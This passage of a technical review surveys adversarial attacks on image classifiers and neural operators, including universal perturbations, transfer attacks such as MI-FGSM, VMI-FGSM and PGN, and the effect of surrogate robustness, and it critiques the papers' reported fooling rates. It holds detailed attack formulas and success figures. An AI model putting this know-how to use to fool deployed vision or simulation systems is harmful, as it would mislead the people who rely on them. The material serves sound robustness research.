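In *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) build a universal perturbation from attacks on single images. They attack each image in a small sample, scale every perturbation to length 1, and put the results into a matrix with one row per image. The matrix's leading singular vector is the universal perturbation.

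When the starting attack is the loss gradient, this method is almost the same as the stacked-Jacobian method with the loss in place of the hidden layer. The loss is a single number, so its Jacobian at each image has one row, the gradient. The attack is therefore a hybrid of the two families: it takes directions from the loss and combines them using a singular vector.

These are the fooling rates on ImageNet with 64 images and an $L_2$ length of 64, on the paper's own scale:

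| Starting attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| FGSM | 31% | 30% | 24% |
| DeepFool | 37% | 33% | 29% |
| Earlier universal method, same 64 images | 36% | 31% | 28% |

FGSM was the weakest of the three starting points on every network, at this length and at two shorter ones. This is probably because it uses much of the $L_2$ length on pixels that barely affect the loss. The loss gradient did best on VGG-19, and DeepFool did best on the other two networks, but at the shortest length, 18, all the rates were between 9% and 13%. Samples of 128 and 1,024 images gave about the same results as samples of 64.

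These lengths are hard to compare with an $L_\infty$ budget of 10. Kamath and colleagues state that pixels range from 0 to 1 and that the average image has a length of 450, but a vector of 150,528 such values cannot have a length above 388. They probably measured lengths after the usual preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.225. On that scale, moving every value by 10 out of 255 gives a length of about 68, close to the 64 in the table. That would make the hidden-layer attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets, with fooling rates of 44% to 60%, clearly stronger. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their attack needs no access to hidden layers and no search for the best layer, $p$ and $q$.

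They also give a theorem to explain why one direction can replace many separate attacks. Let $\lambda$ be the average squared cosine of the angle between the leading direction and the images' attack directions. By the theorem, if $\lambda$ is close to 1, a universal perturbation of comparable length has a fooling rate not much lower than the original attack's.

The proof has a gap because it lets the sign of the perturbation vary between images. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, all the attack directions lie on one line, so $\lambda = 1$, but images from the two classes have to move in opposite directions along it. A fixed perturbation can therefore fool the classifier on only half the images, although the theorem guarantees all of them. With the better sign, the proof guarantees at least half the rate stated in the theorem.

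A second theorem shows that if the leading direction is clearly separated from the next one, the number of images needed to estimate it grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$ and only logarithmically with the number of pixels. Khrulkov and Oseledets had assumed that a small batch would be enough for their version.

### Perturbations optimised on the loss

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, applied the idea behind PGD to universal perturbations. They maximise the average loss over many images,

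$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i),\ \beta\}$$

by taking a gradient step on one small batch after another. The cap $\beta$ stops a single image with an enormous loss from dominating the average.

With 5,000 images and ten passes through them, the attack lowered VGG-16's accuracy on the validation images from 70.9% to 22.5%. The DeepFool-based method lowered it to 36.0% and took more than six times as long. The attack improved sharply once the number of images exceeded the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.

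Later versions became much stronger. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, list fooling rates for many methods, including these:

| Method | Images used | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | 64 from ImageNet | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepFool steps | 10,000 from ImageNet | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| DF-UAP | ImageNet training images | 94.3% | 95.0% |
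| Cos-UAP | ImageNet training images | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Fast Feature Fool | No ImageNet images | 47.1% | 43.6% |
| GD-UAP | No ImageNet images | 63.1% | 64.7% |
| DF-UAP | Photographs from COCO, another dataset | 92.2% | 91.6% |

DF-UAP and Cos-UAP optimise the perturbation directly by gradient steps, much as one trains a network's weights. The singular-vector attack reached 44% on ResNet50. For the same network, *FG-UAP* (2022) lists 95.0% for DF-UAP and 96.2% for its own method. The singular-vector attack is therefore no stronger than these methods when the attacker has enough images.

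Singular vectors do better when images are scarce. Kuvshinova and colleagues tested them and the method of Shafahi and colleagues with 256 images and a budget of 10/255. Singular vectors had the higher fooling rate on all nine networks, by factors of 1.5 to 2.9. On ResNet152 the rates were 35.9% and 15.1%, and on ViT 26.0% and 17.1%. However, Kuvshinova and colleagues used another 5,000 images to choose the layer and $q$ for the singular vectors, so that attack relied on far more than 256 images.

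(Their main proposal is a sparse version that alters 5% of the pixels and fooled ResNet152 on 94.8% of the images. It may move those pixels across their full range, which makes the perturbation more than three times as long in $L_2$ as the other two, so the rates aren't comparable.)

A few hundred images can be enough for optimised attacks too. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods using 10,000 images and using 500. With 500, SGA, which combines gradients from many small batches before each step, still reached 92.6% on VGG-16. The method of Shafahi and colleagues fell from 90.3% to 18.9% on ResNet152, but only from 92.9% to 65.5% on VGG-19, slightly above the singular-vector attack's 63%.

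Singular vectors therefore have an advantage only when the attacker has very few images, perhaps a few dozen, and nobody appears to have tested SGA or DF-UAP with 64 images. An attacker with so few could also use methods that need no ImageNet images at all. One of these, Fast Feature Fool, maximises the activity of the hidden layers and was weaker than singular vectors on both VGG networks, but GD-UAP, which develops the same idea, was stronger on both.

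## Whether the examples fool other networks

Many of the universal perturbations also fooled networks that the attacker had not used to compute them. Perturbations for single images can do the same.

In a transfer test, researchers usually start with images that every network in the test classifies correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. They attack one network, the surrogate, within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, and then test the other networks, the targets, on the resulting images. The attack uses no feedback from the targets. The success rate is the share of images that a target misclassifies, and the rate on the surrogate is a white-box score.

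### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

Suppose a change to an image has two components, $a$ and $b$, and an $L_2$ length of at most 1. It raises the surrogate's loss by $a + 2b^2$ and the target's by $a$, so only the surrogate responds to $b$. At the clean image, the surrogate's gradient is (1, 0), so FGM makes the change (1, 0) and raises both losses by 1. PGD starts from a random point where $b$ isn't exactly zero, so the gradient also moves it along $b$, and it ends at (0.25, 0.97) or (0.25, −0.97). This raises the surrogate's loss by 2.13 but the target's by only 0.25.

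*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* found the same pattern in real networks in 2017. In its terms, FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it relies on a single linear approximation, while I-FGSM "overfits" it by climbing into local maxima that other networks don't share. The paper's remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum to I-FGSM:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})$$

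The step size $\alpha$ is the budget divided by the number of steps. With $\mu = 0$ this is I-FGSM, and with $\mu = 1$ each step follows the sum of all the gradients so far. Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ length keeps one large gradient from dominating the sum. If a pixel's scaled gradients are 3, −1 and 1, I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again. The running sums are 3, 2 and 3, so MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ moves it up every time.

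The 2017 tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16 out of 255, ten steps and $\mu = 1$. These are the success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

I-FGSM was the stronger white-box attack but transferred worse than FGSM, including in ten of the twelve pairings of four normally trained networks. I-FGSM's success rate on other networks fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Neither attack often fooled three adversarially trained networks, where MI-FGSM succeeded on 7.8% to 15.2% of the images.

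Besides overfitting, the length of the perturbations may help explain why I-FGSM transfers less well than FGSM. FGSM moves every pixel by the full 16, but with ten steps of 1.6, I-FGSM moves a pixel that far only if all ten steps go the same way. If the signs were random from step to step, the typical change would be about 5. I-FGSM's perturbations are therefore shorter in $L_2$, even though both attacks have the same $L_\infty$ budget. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* measured steadier step directions for MI-FGSM and suggests that the resulting increase in $L_2$ length may help transfer.

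A second experiment in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* supports the overfitting account more directly. Each of four networks served in turn as the target, while the attack used the averaged logits of the other three. I-FGSM now transferred better than FGSM to all four targets, with success rates of 72.1% against 45.7% on Inception v3 and 43.5% against 35.9% on ResNet-152. MI-FGSM reached 87.9% and 69.6%. So the harm to transfer comes from exploiting the peculiarities of one network, not from the extra steps themselves, and averaging three surrogates reduces the influence of each one's peculiarities. The paper compares this to training a classifier, where the image corresponds to the weights and the surrogates to the training data.

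### The transfer table for OSSA

Because FGSM can transfer better than I-FGSM, an attack that loses to PGD in white-box tests might still be good at fooling other networks. OSSA could be such an attack. Zhao and colleagues tested its transfer on MNIST with a LeNet, a VGG network and an adversarially trained version of each, using perturbations with an $L_2$ length of 2.0:

| Surrogate | Target: LeNet | Target: VGG | Target: LeNet, adversarially trained | Target: VGG, adversarially trained |
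|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 100% | 53.64% | 27.92% | 15.06% |
| VGG | 62.02% | 100% | 17.83% | 29.24% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 88.49% | 76.93% | 100% | 94.15% |
| VGG, adversarially trained | 82.20% | 74.45% | 90.04% | 100% |

Examples from the normally trained networks fooled the adversarially trained ones 22.51% of the time on average. The average in the other direction was 80.52%. Zhao and colleagues call the second result surprising and suggest that adversarial training is less specific to OSSA because its perturbations lie in a single subspace, but they leave the question open.

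The table has no column for FGM or PGD, so it doesn't show that OSSA transfers better than either. Its asymmetry is also hard to attribute to adversarial training alone, because Zhao and colleagues also replaced the ReLU activations with ELU, a smoother function, in the adversarially trained versions.

The white-box scores of 100% are also odd, because a single OSSA step in the same paper needed a length of 2.1 to fool the MNIST network on 90% of the images. Zhao and colleagues may have taken repeated steps in the transfer test, or kept only the images that fooled the surrogate. Either choice would change what the other twelve numbers mean.

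### The 2026 benchmark

Transfer attacks have improved greatly since 2017. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred of them and tested them under the same settings. They computed the examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other standard networks, including four vision transformers, and on five defences. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255.

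These are the average success rates for six of the 27 attacks that the review classes as gradient-based:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven standard networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 54.6% | 40.8% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 75.7% | 57.8% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 86.7% | 60.3% |

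I-FGSM transferred worst of all 27 attacks, although it fooled the surrogate almost every time. The white-box score is a poor guide to transfer here, since every attack except FGSM fooled the surrogate on at least 95.5% of the images.

The averages that Wang and colleagues publish include the surrogate, which favors the iterative attacks. FGSM leads I-FGSM by 2.6 percentage points in their table (30.3% to 27.7%), but by 7 points when the surrogate is excluded.

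The scores for some defences are also misleading. All 27 attacks scored between 39.7% and 49.7% on the adversarially trained target. The success rate counts every misclassified image, and an adversarially trained ImageNet network gets many clean images wrong, so it would probably misclassify most of that 40% without any attack.

*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) introduced VMI-FGSM. At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current image and at 20 random points around it. These points can differ from the current image by up to 24 out of 255 in each pixel, which is more than the attack is allowed to change the original image. The attack subtracts the gradient at the current image from the average gradient at the 20 points, and adds the difference, which Wang and He call the "gradient variance", to the gradient in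 the next step. If the gradients change little from one step to the next, the sum is close to the average gradient around the image, so a slope that exists only at one exact point has little influence.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, this raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 43.6% for MI-FGSM to 71.7%, and both attacks still fooled the surrogate on every image. (For the same networks and settings, the 2017 paper had measured 48.8% for MI-FGSM. The two papers drew different random images, so a gap of a few points between papers means little.)

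Ten steps of VMI-FGSM take 210 gradients, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. I-FGSM would probably not transfer any better if it used that many gradients to take more steps, since its transfer declined with added steps in 2017 tests. The extra gradients improve transfer when the attack computes them at points around the current image, as VMI-FGSM does.

Ten of the 21 attacks that the table lists after VMI-FGSM have a lower average than it does. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, since leaving out a strong rival can make a new method look better. They found the same problem in other categories of attack. For example, several attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient did worse than an older attack of the same type.

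OPS, one of those image-transforming attacks, has the best score in the benchmark's first two categories. It applies random transformations and noise, and it fooled the twelve targets on 90.4% of the images on average. It still follows the gradient of a loss, but the loss covers many altered copies of the image.

A third category is more like output-sensitivity attacks. TAP pushes the activations of all the hidden layers away from their values on the clean image, and ILA does this at one chosen layer. The best attacks in this category do more than maximise this movement. BFA, which performs best, separates the hidden features that support the correct class from those that count against it, and treats the two groups differently. Wang and colleagues conclude that some features matter more to a decision than others, and that a good attack finds the ones that many networks rely on. A large movement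 in features that only the surrogate uses would not help fool other networks.

### Looking for flat maxima

PGN and MEF, the two leading gradient-based attacks, both look for a flat maximum, where the loss is high and stays high in the surrounding region. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, measures flatness by the largest gradient near the perturbed image. The attacker then solves

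$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \Big[L(x',y) - \lambda \max_{\|x''-x'\|\le\zeta}\|\nabla_x L(x'',y)\|_2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\zeta$ the size of the neighbourhood.

Following the gradient of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives. If $u$ is the loss gradient at $x''$ scaled to length 1, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives there, the gradient of the penalty is $\lambda Hu$. PGN approximates $Hu$ with two ordinary gradients a small distance $h$ apart:

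$$Hu \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x'',y) - \nabla_x L(x''-hu,\,y)}{h}$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ times this from the gradient at $x''$ gives a weighted average of the two gradients, with weights $1-\lambda/h$ and $\lambda/h$, so each step partly follows the gradient at a point slightly downhill.

The idea comes from research on training, where networks whose weights lie in a flat minimum of the loss often do better on new images. For an attack, we can picture the target's loss surface as the surrogate's, shifted slightly to one side. An example on a narrow peak might have a loss of 6 on the surrogate but 1 on the target, while an example on a plateau with a loss of 4 on the surrogate would still have a loss of nearly 4 on the target.

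*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* added a gradient penalty to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the penalty significantly raised each attack's average success rate across seven other networks.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF, measured how flat the loss was around examples from nine attacks and compared this with how well the examples transferred. The rank correlation between the two was very strong on both surrogates. The spread of the loss values around an example predicted transfer better than the paper's other measure of flatness.

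The correlation is weaker evidence than the test with the added penalty, which comes closer to changing only flatness. Nine attacks are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides flatness. An attack that averages gradients over a neighbourhood tends to end in a flatter region, but the averaging could improve transfer for another reason, such as by filtering out the surrogate's peculiarities.

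Flatness is also useless without a high loss. A clean image that the network classifies confidently has a loss near zero and almost no gradient, so the loss around it is very flat, but the image isn't adversarial. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) identifies this trade-off as the main difficulty, because an attack that favors flatness too much is weaker.

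OSSA and the singular-vector attacks instead use steep directions at the clean image, without accounting for the surroundings of the perturbed image. In principle, a perturbation could start in a steep direction and end in a flat region, but for short steps these two properties seem to conflict. When the logits are linear, the loss gradient after a small step $\delta$ is about $g + G\delta$, and for a given length of $\delta$, $G\delta$ is longest along the leading eigenvector. A short step along that eigenvector, with the sign that raises the loss, therefore tends to end where the loss is still steep. This approximation may fail for the much longer perturbations used in transfer tests.

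### How much depends on the surrogate

The same attack can transfer well or badly depending on the surrogate, the network the attacker runs it on. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) studied this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* using targeted attacks, which usually transfer much less well than untargeted ones. They used ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different $L_2$ budgets as surrogates. They attacked 1,000 images for 300 steps, combining momentum, random image transformations and gradient smoothing, within an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255.

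These are the average targeted success rates on ten other networks, for two different losses:

| Loss | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained with a budget of 0.1 | Surrogate trained with a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10.3% | 43.9% | 53.9% |
| Logit of the target class | 35.0% | 62.5% | 52.2% |

A training budget of 0.1 is tiny compared with an attack that moves every pixel by 16/255, which has an $L_2$ length of about 24 when pixels run from 0 to 1. Yet the slight robustness it gave the surrogate quadrupled the success rate with cross-entropy. The gain extended to very different kinds of network. On CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, attacks using the logit loss succeeded 0.4% of the time when built on the ordinary surrogate, 11.2% on the slightly robust one and 26.7% on the one trained with a budget of 1.

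On convolutional targets, success peaked at a training budget of about 0.1, then dropped substantially as the surrogate became more robust. Springer and colleagues explain this by looking at features, the patterns in the input that a network responds to. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile features that other networks may not share. They found that the features of a slightly robust network overlapped with those of every ordinary network they tested. They suggest that a very robust network is insensitive to many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged. Against adversarially trained targets, however, success kept rising substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

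Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran a larger test with untargeted attacks. They applied adversarial training to 36 architectures with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, then used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack had a budget of 16/255. Their scores are the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

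| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks than ordinary surrogates against both kinds of target. The adversarially trained targets classified only about 59% to 69% of clean images correctly. Examples from ordinary surrogates lowered that accuracy by less than 20 percentage points on average, while examples from adversarially trained surrogates lowered it by about 50. Awad and colleagues attribute this to shared features. They show that in one network, adversarial training shifted the most influential pixels from feather textures to an ostrich's head, body and legs. This agrees with the account of Springer and colleagues, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for it.

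Awad and colleagues used an ordinary loss-gradient attack on ImageNet and found the same asymmetry as in the OSSA table. The 80.52% therefore need not be due to anything special about the Fisher eigenvector.

Their attack, MIG, replaces the gradient in MI-FGSM with integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's predictions. The method averages the gradient over copies of the image that brighten step by step from black to the original, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's value. MIG moves pixels by the sign of the result, so the multiplication has little effect and MIG mostly follows a gradient averaged over darker copies. The 2026 benchmark supports this reading, because MIG has the same overall average (47.9%) as SIM, an attack that only averages gradients over darkened copies, and nearly the same score on every target.

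Awad and colleagues chose MIG over PGD because it transferred better between five networks in a preliminary test. Their claim that PGD lacked the ability to transfer is too strong, since I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of the images in the benchmark, compared with 69.0% for MIG. MIG took about seven times as long as 20-step PGD. VMI-FGSM, PGN and MEF all transferred better than MIG in the benchmark.

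Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tried nine attacks on 181 networks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Their defended networks came from RobustBench. This table gives the average number of percentage points that the nine attacks added to the targets' error rates:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
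|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended, of median robustness | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

An attacker does best with a surrogate of the same kind as the target. Fenaux and colleagues modelled the choice as a game in which the attacker picks an attack and a surrogate while the defender decides whether to defend the target. Allowing defended surrogates raised the expected damage on CIFAR-10 from 4.61 to 17.19 points of added error, a factor of 3.73, and on ImageNet by a factor of 2.15. The damage is still moderate in absolute terms, but earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended surrogates, had made defended networks look safer from transfer attacks than they were.

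The results for undefended targets contradict those of Awad and colleagues, whose robust surrogates did better on these targets too. This is probably because the surrogates differed in how robust they were. Awad and colleagues trained theirs to resist changes of 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, whereas the RobustBench networks mostly resist changes as large as the attacks that Fenaux and colleagues used. Springer and colleagues found that attacks transfer less well once the surrogate is more than slightly robust, which would produce this difference. The larger attack budget that Awad and colleagues used may also have contributed.

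Fenaux and colleagues found no clear relation between the robustness of a defended surrogate and its success against defended targets. They compared ten surrogates, and the correlations for the nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

When AutoAttack was used as a transfer attack from undefended surrogates to undefended CIFAR-10 targets, it added 90.6 points of error, about as much as the specialised transfer attacks Admix (90.3) and PGN (89.4). On ImageNet it added 27.0 points, compared with 46.9 for Admix and 41.4 for PGN. So a strong white-box attack can transfer well, and conclusions from ImageNet may not hold for small images.

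### The comparison nobody has published

The white-box tests lack an equal-budget comparison with PGD, and the transfer tests appear to lack one too. The benchmark's table of gradient-based attacks includes no method based on the Fisher matrix or singular vectors. Khrulkov and Oseledets ran a different test, because their universal perturbations had to work on many images at once.

*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) comes close to testing transfer between networks. It uses the singular vectors of a surrogate network's Jacobian as promising directions for attacking a target whose gradients are unavailable. This made the attack more efficient on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the attacker also queries the target and can adjust the perturbation based on its outputs, so the result doesn't measure how often a perturbation would succeed without that feedback.

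The closest equal-budget comparison comes from Springer and colleagues, who tested two losses with the same surrogates, budget and number of steps. One attack raises the logit of the target class and ignores the other logits, so it follows a single row of the logit Jacobian and is in that sense an output-sensitivity attack. The other follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The logit attack transferred better to all ten target networks from the ordinary surrogate and from the slightly robust one. From the surrogate trained with a budget of 1, the cross-entropy attack transferred better to seven of the ten.

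The logit loss may do better because the attack runs for 300 steps, not because its initial direction is better. Once the surrogate is confident in the target class, the softmax saturates and shrinks the cross-entropy gradient but not the logit's. A single step at the clean image would not give the logit loss this advantage. The result therefore supports attacking chosen outputs over many steps, but it is weak evidence about the leading singular vector, which moves all the outputs together.

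On ImageNet, OSSA barely beat FGM in the white-box test, so its examples would probably transfer about as well as FGM's. In the $L_2$ tests of *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which used several surrogates and targeted ResNet-152, FGM succeeded on 46.6% of the images, the iterative version on 44.7% and the momentum version on 81.4%. OSSA could therefore match FGM, and even beat plain iteration, but still fall far behind iteration with momentum.

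## Whether sensitivity predicts vulnerability

The leading Fisher eigenvalue could be a useful measurement even if its eigenvector makes a mediocre attack. If a network is easy to fool on images with large eigenvalues, a defender could find its weak points without attacking it, and could try to train networks with smaller eigenvalues.

### Comparing images, networks and layers

In a sample of 800 images, Zhao and colleagues found that the minimal perturbation tended to be smaller for images with a higher maximum Fisher eigenvalue.

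The network's confidence could produce much of this relation on its own. Take two classes and linear logits, let $q$ be the probability of the wrong class, and let $\|d\|$ be the slope of the difference between the logits. The largest eigenvalue and the distance to the boundary are then

$$\lambda_1 = q(1-q)\,\|d\|^2, \qquad r = \frac{\ln\left((1-q)/q\right)}{\|d\|}$$

With a slope of 2, three images might look like this:

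| Probability of the wrong class | Largest eigenvalue | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The distance falls as the eigenvalue rises, although the slope is the same throughout. The images differ only in how unsure the network is, which a defender can see from the probabilities. To test whether the eigenvalue adds information beyond the probabilities, one would have to compare images that the network classifies with equal confidence.

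Comparing eigenvalues between networks is riskier because they depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every prediction and every minimal perturbation unchanged, but it lowers the eigenvalue for the image in the middle row from 0.64 to 0.0004, because the probability of the predicted class is then almost 1. Dividing the logits by 10 instead also lowers the eigenvalue, to 0.01, because their gradients shrink. DeepFool's distance estimate avoids this problem because rescaling changes the logit gap and its gradient by the same factor.

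Khrulkov and Oseledets compared layers instead of images, and found that a layer with a larger singular value did not always give a higher fooling rate. This doesn't contradict the result from the 800 images, because sensitivity can rank images within one network fairly well and still rank layers badly. A hidden layer's singular value depends on the layer's scale, which is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes the hidden layer's singular values ten times larger without changing the function the network computes. The same perturbation therefore fools the network equally often. Later layers can also shrink a disturbance that is large at the hidden layer.

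### Networks that stand in for simulations

Neural operators give a cleaner test because they have no softmax to distort the measurements. A neural operator is a network that approximates a physical simulation. For example, it can predict a fluid's later velocity from its current velocity, much faster than a numerical solver could. An attacker tries to make the prediction badly wrong.

The correct answer also changes with the input. A classifier should keep its label when a cat picture gets slightly brighter, but a neural operator has to react to a change in the initial velocity as strongly as the real fluid would. Sun (2025, revised 2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, therefore studies the error $e(x) = f(x) - s(x)$, where $f$ is the network and $s$ the solver. If $J_f$ and $J_e$ are the Jacobians of the network and of the error, there are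 three ways to predict the damage from an attack:

- The network's operator norm is the largest singular value of $J_f$. It gives the most that the prediction can move per unit of input.
- The error's operator norm is the largest singular value of $J_e$. It gives the most that the error vector can move.
- The error-aligned measure is $\|J_e^\top e\|_2$. It gives the fastest rate at which $\frac{1}{2}\|e\|_2^2$ can grow.

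The error-aligned measure is the length of a loss gradient, so comparing it with the error's operator norm repeats the comparison between loss-gradient and output-sensitivity attacks. The two attack directions can differ because the operator norm doesn't depend on the current error. Suppose $J_e$ stretches the first of two inputs by 3 and the second by 1, and the current error is (0.1, 1). A step along the leading singular vector, (1, 0), changes the error quickly, but in a component that starts near zero. With a budget of 0.1, that step raises the half-squared error by 0.075, compared with 0.113 for a step along the loss gradient. With a budget of 1, the singular-vector step raises it more, by 4.8 compared with 1.9.

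Sun attacked networks trained on three standard problems: the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid in one dimension; Darcy flow, in which a fluid seeps through porous material; and the Navier–Stokes equations in two dimensions. For Darcy flow, the attacker flips cells between two kinds of material. These are the correlations between each measure and the rise in error that the attack achieved, at the smallest and largest budgets:

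| Problem and budget | Network's operator norm | Error's operator norm | Error-aligned measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.005 | −0.27 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Burgers, 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Darcy flow, 2 flips | −0.34 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Darcy flow, 1,722 flips | −0.42 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The error-aligned measure usually predicts the damage best. Its near-perfect score at the smallest budget on the Burgers problem is almost guaranteed, though, because for a tiny budget the rise in the half-squared error is the budget times this measure. At the larger budgets, which are more informative, its lead over the error's operator norm on that problem shrinks to 0.01.

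On Navier–Stokes, the order reverses at budgets of 32 and 64, where the network's own operator norm correlates best. This fits the example with two inputs, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 20 inputs to a single network, and one input has by far the largest error-aligned measure and the largest rise in error at every budget. Rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is still higher for the error-aligned measure at a budget of 32 (0.63, against 0.61 for the network's norm), but lower at 64 (0.46 against 0.54).

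On the Burgers problem, Sun also found that the attack's final perturbation was typically about 39° from the loss gradient and about 75° from the leading singular vector of $J_e$. With 1,024 input values, two random directions would be almost at right angles, so the perturbation was partly aligned with the singular vector.

An attack that only moves the prediction did much worse than an attack on the true error. On the Burgers problem, it left an average error of 0.103 at a budget of 0.125 and 0.099 at a budget eight times as large, while the attack on the true error left 0.131 and 0.726. This is because the network and the solver were most sensitive to nearly the same change in the input. In the Fourier neural operators that Sun examined, the cosine between their leading singular vectors was at least 0.996, averaged over five inputs. Pushing the input in that direction moves the prediction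 a long way, but the correct answer moves with it. In a DeepONet, another kind of neural operator, the cosine was only 0.125, and the network's leading direction nearly matched that of the error. An attack on the prediction alone would probably have done much better there.

The Darcy flow results show most clearly that a more robust network can be more sensitive. Sun trained several networks on different kinds of perturbed input. The one trained on attacks against the true error was the most robust, and its error rose less than a fifth as much under attack as that of the baseline network, which had no such training. Yet its error had the largest operator norm of all, 85% above the baseline's. The operator norm of its predictions was also higher, at 2.29 compared with the baseline's 1.25 (in thousandths), and closer to the solver's 3.38. Of the three measures, only the error-aligned one changed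 in the same direction as vulnerability, falling by a third.

### Which inputs an attack chooses

Sensitivity could also predict which inputs an attacker will change. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested this with four network architectures on a simulated heat exchanger of the kind used in nuclear engineering. The networks predict the pressure and velocity throughout the channel from 102 numbers: the fluid's inlet velocity and temperature, and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall. All four had errors of only 1.3% to 1.5% on clean test data.

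The attacker changes at most $k$ inputs and keeps each changed input within one standard deviation of its training average. The attack finds the changes by differential evolution, which mutates and recombines a population of candidates and keeps the better ones, so it needs no gradients. The attack succeeds if the prediction moves by more than 30%.

Roy and colleagues take the sensitivity to input $i$ to be the length $s_i$ of its column in the Jacobian, and measure how concentrated the sensitivity is with

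$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This number is 1 if all the sensitivity lies in one input and 102 if it is spread evenly. The last column of the table gives the correlation, over the heat-flux inputs, between their sensitivity and how often successful attacks changed them:

| Architecture | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | Mean $s_i$ | Success, 1 input | Success, 3 inputs | Success, 10 inputs | Correlation |
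|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | −0.47 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 0.99 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 0.57 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 0.50 |

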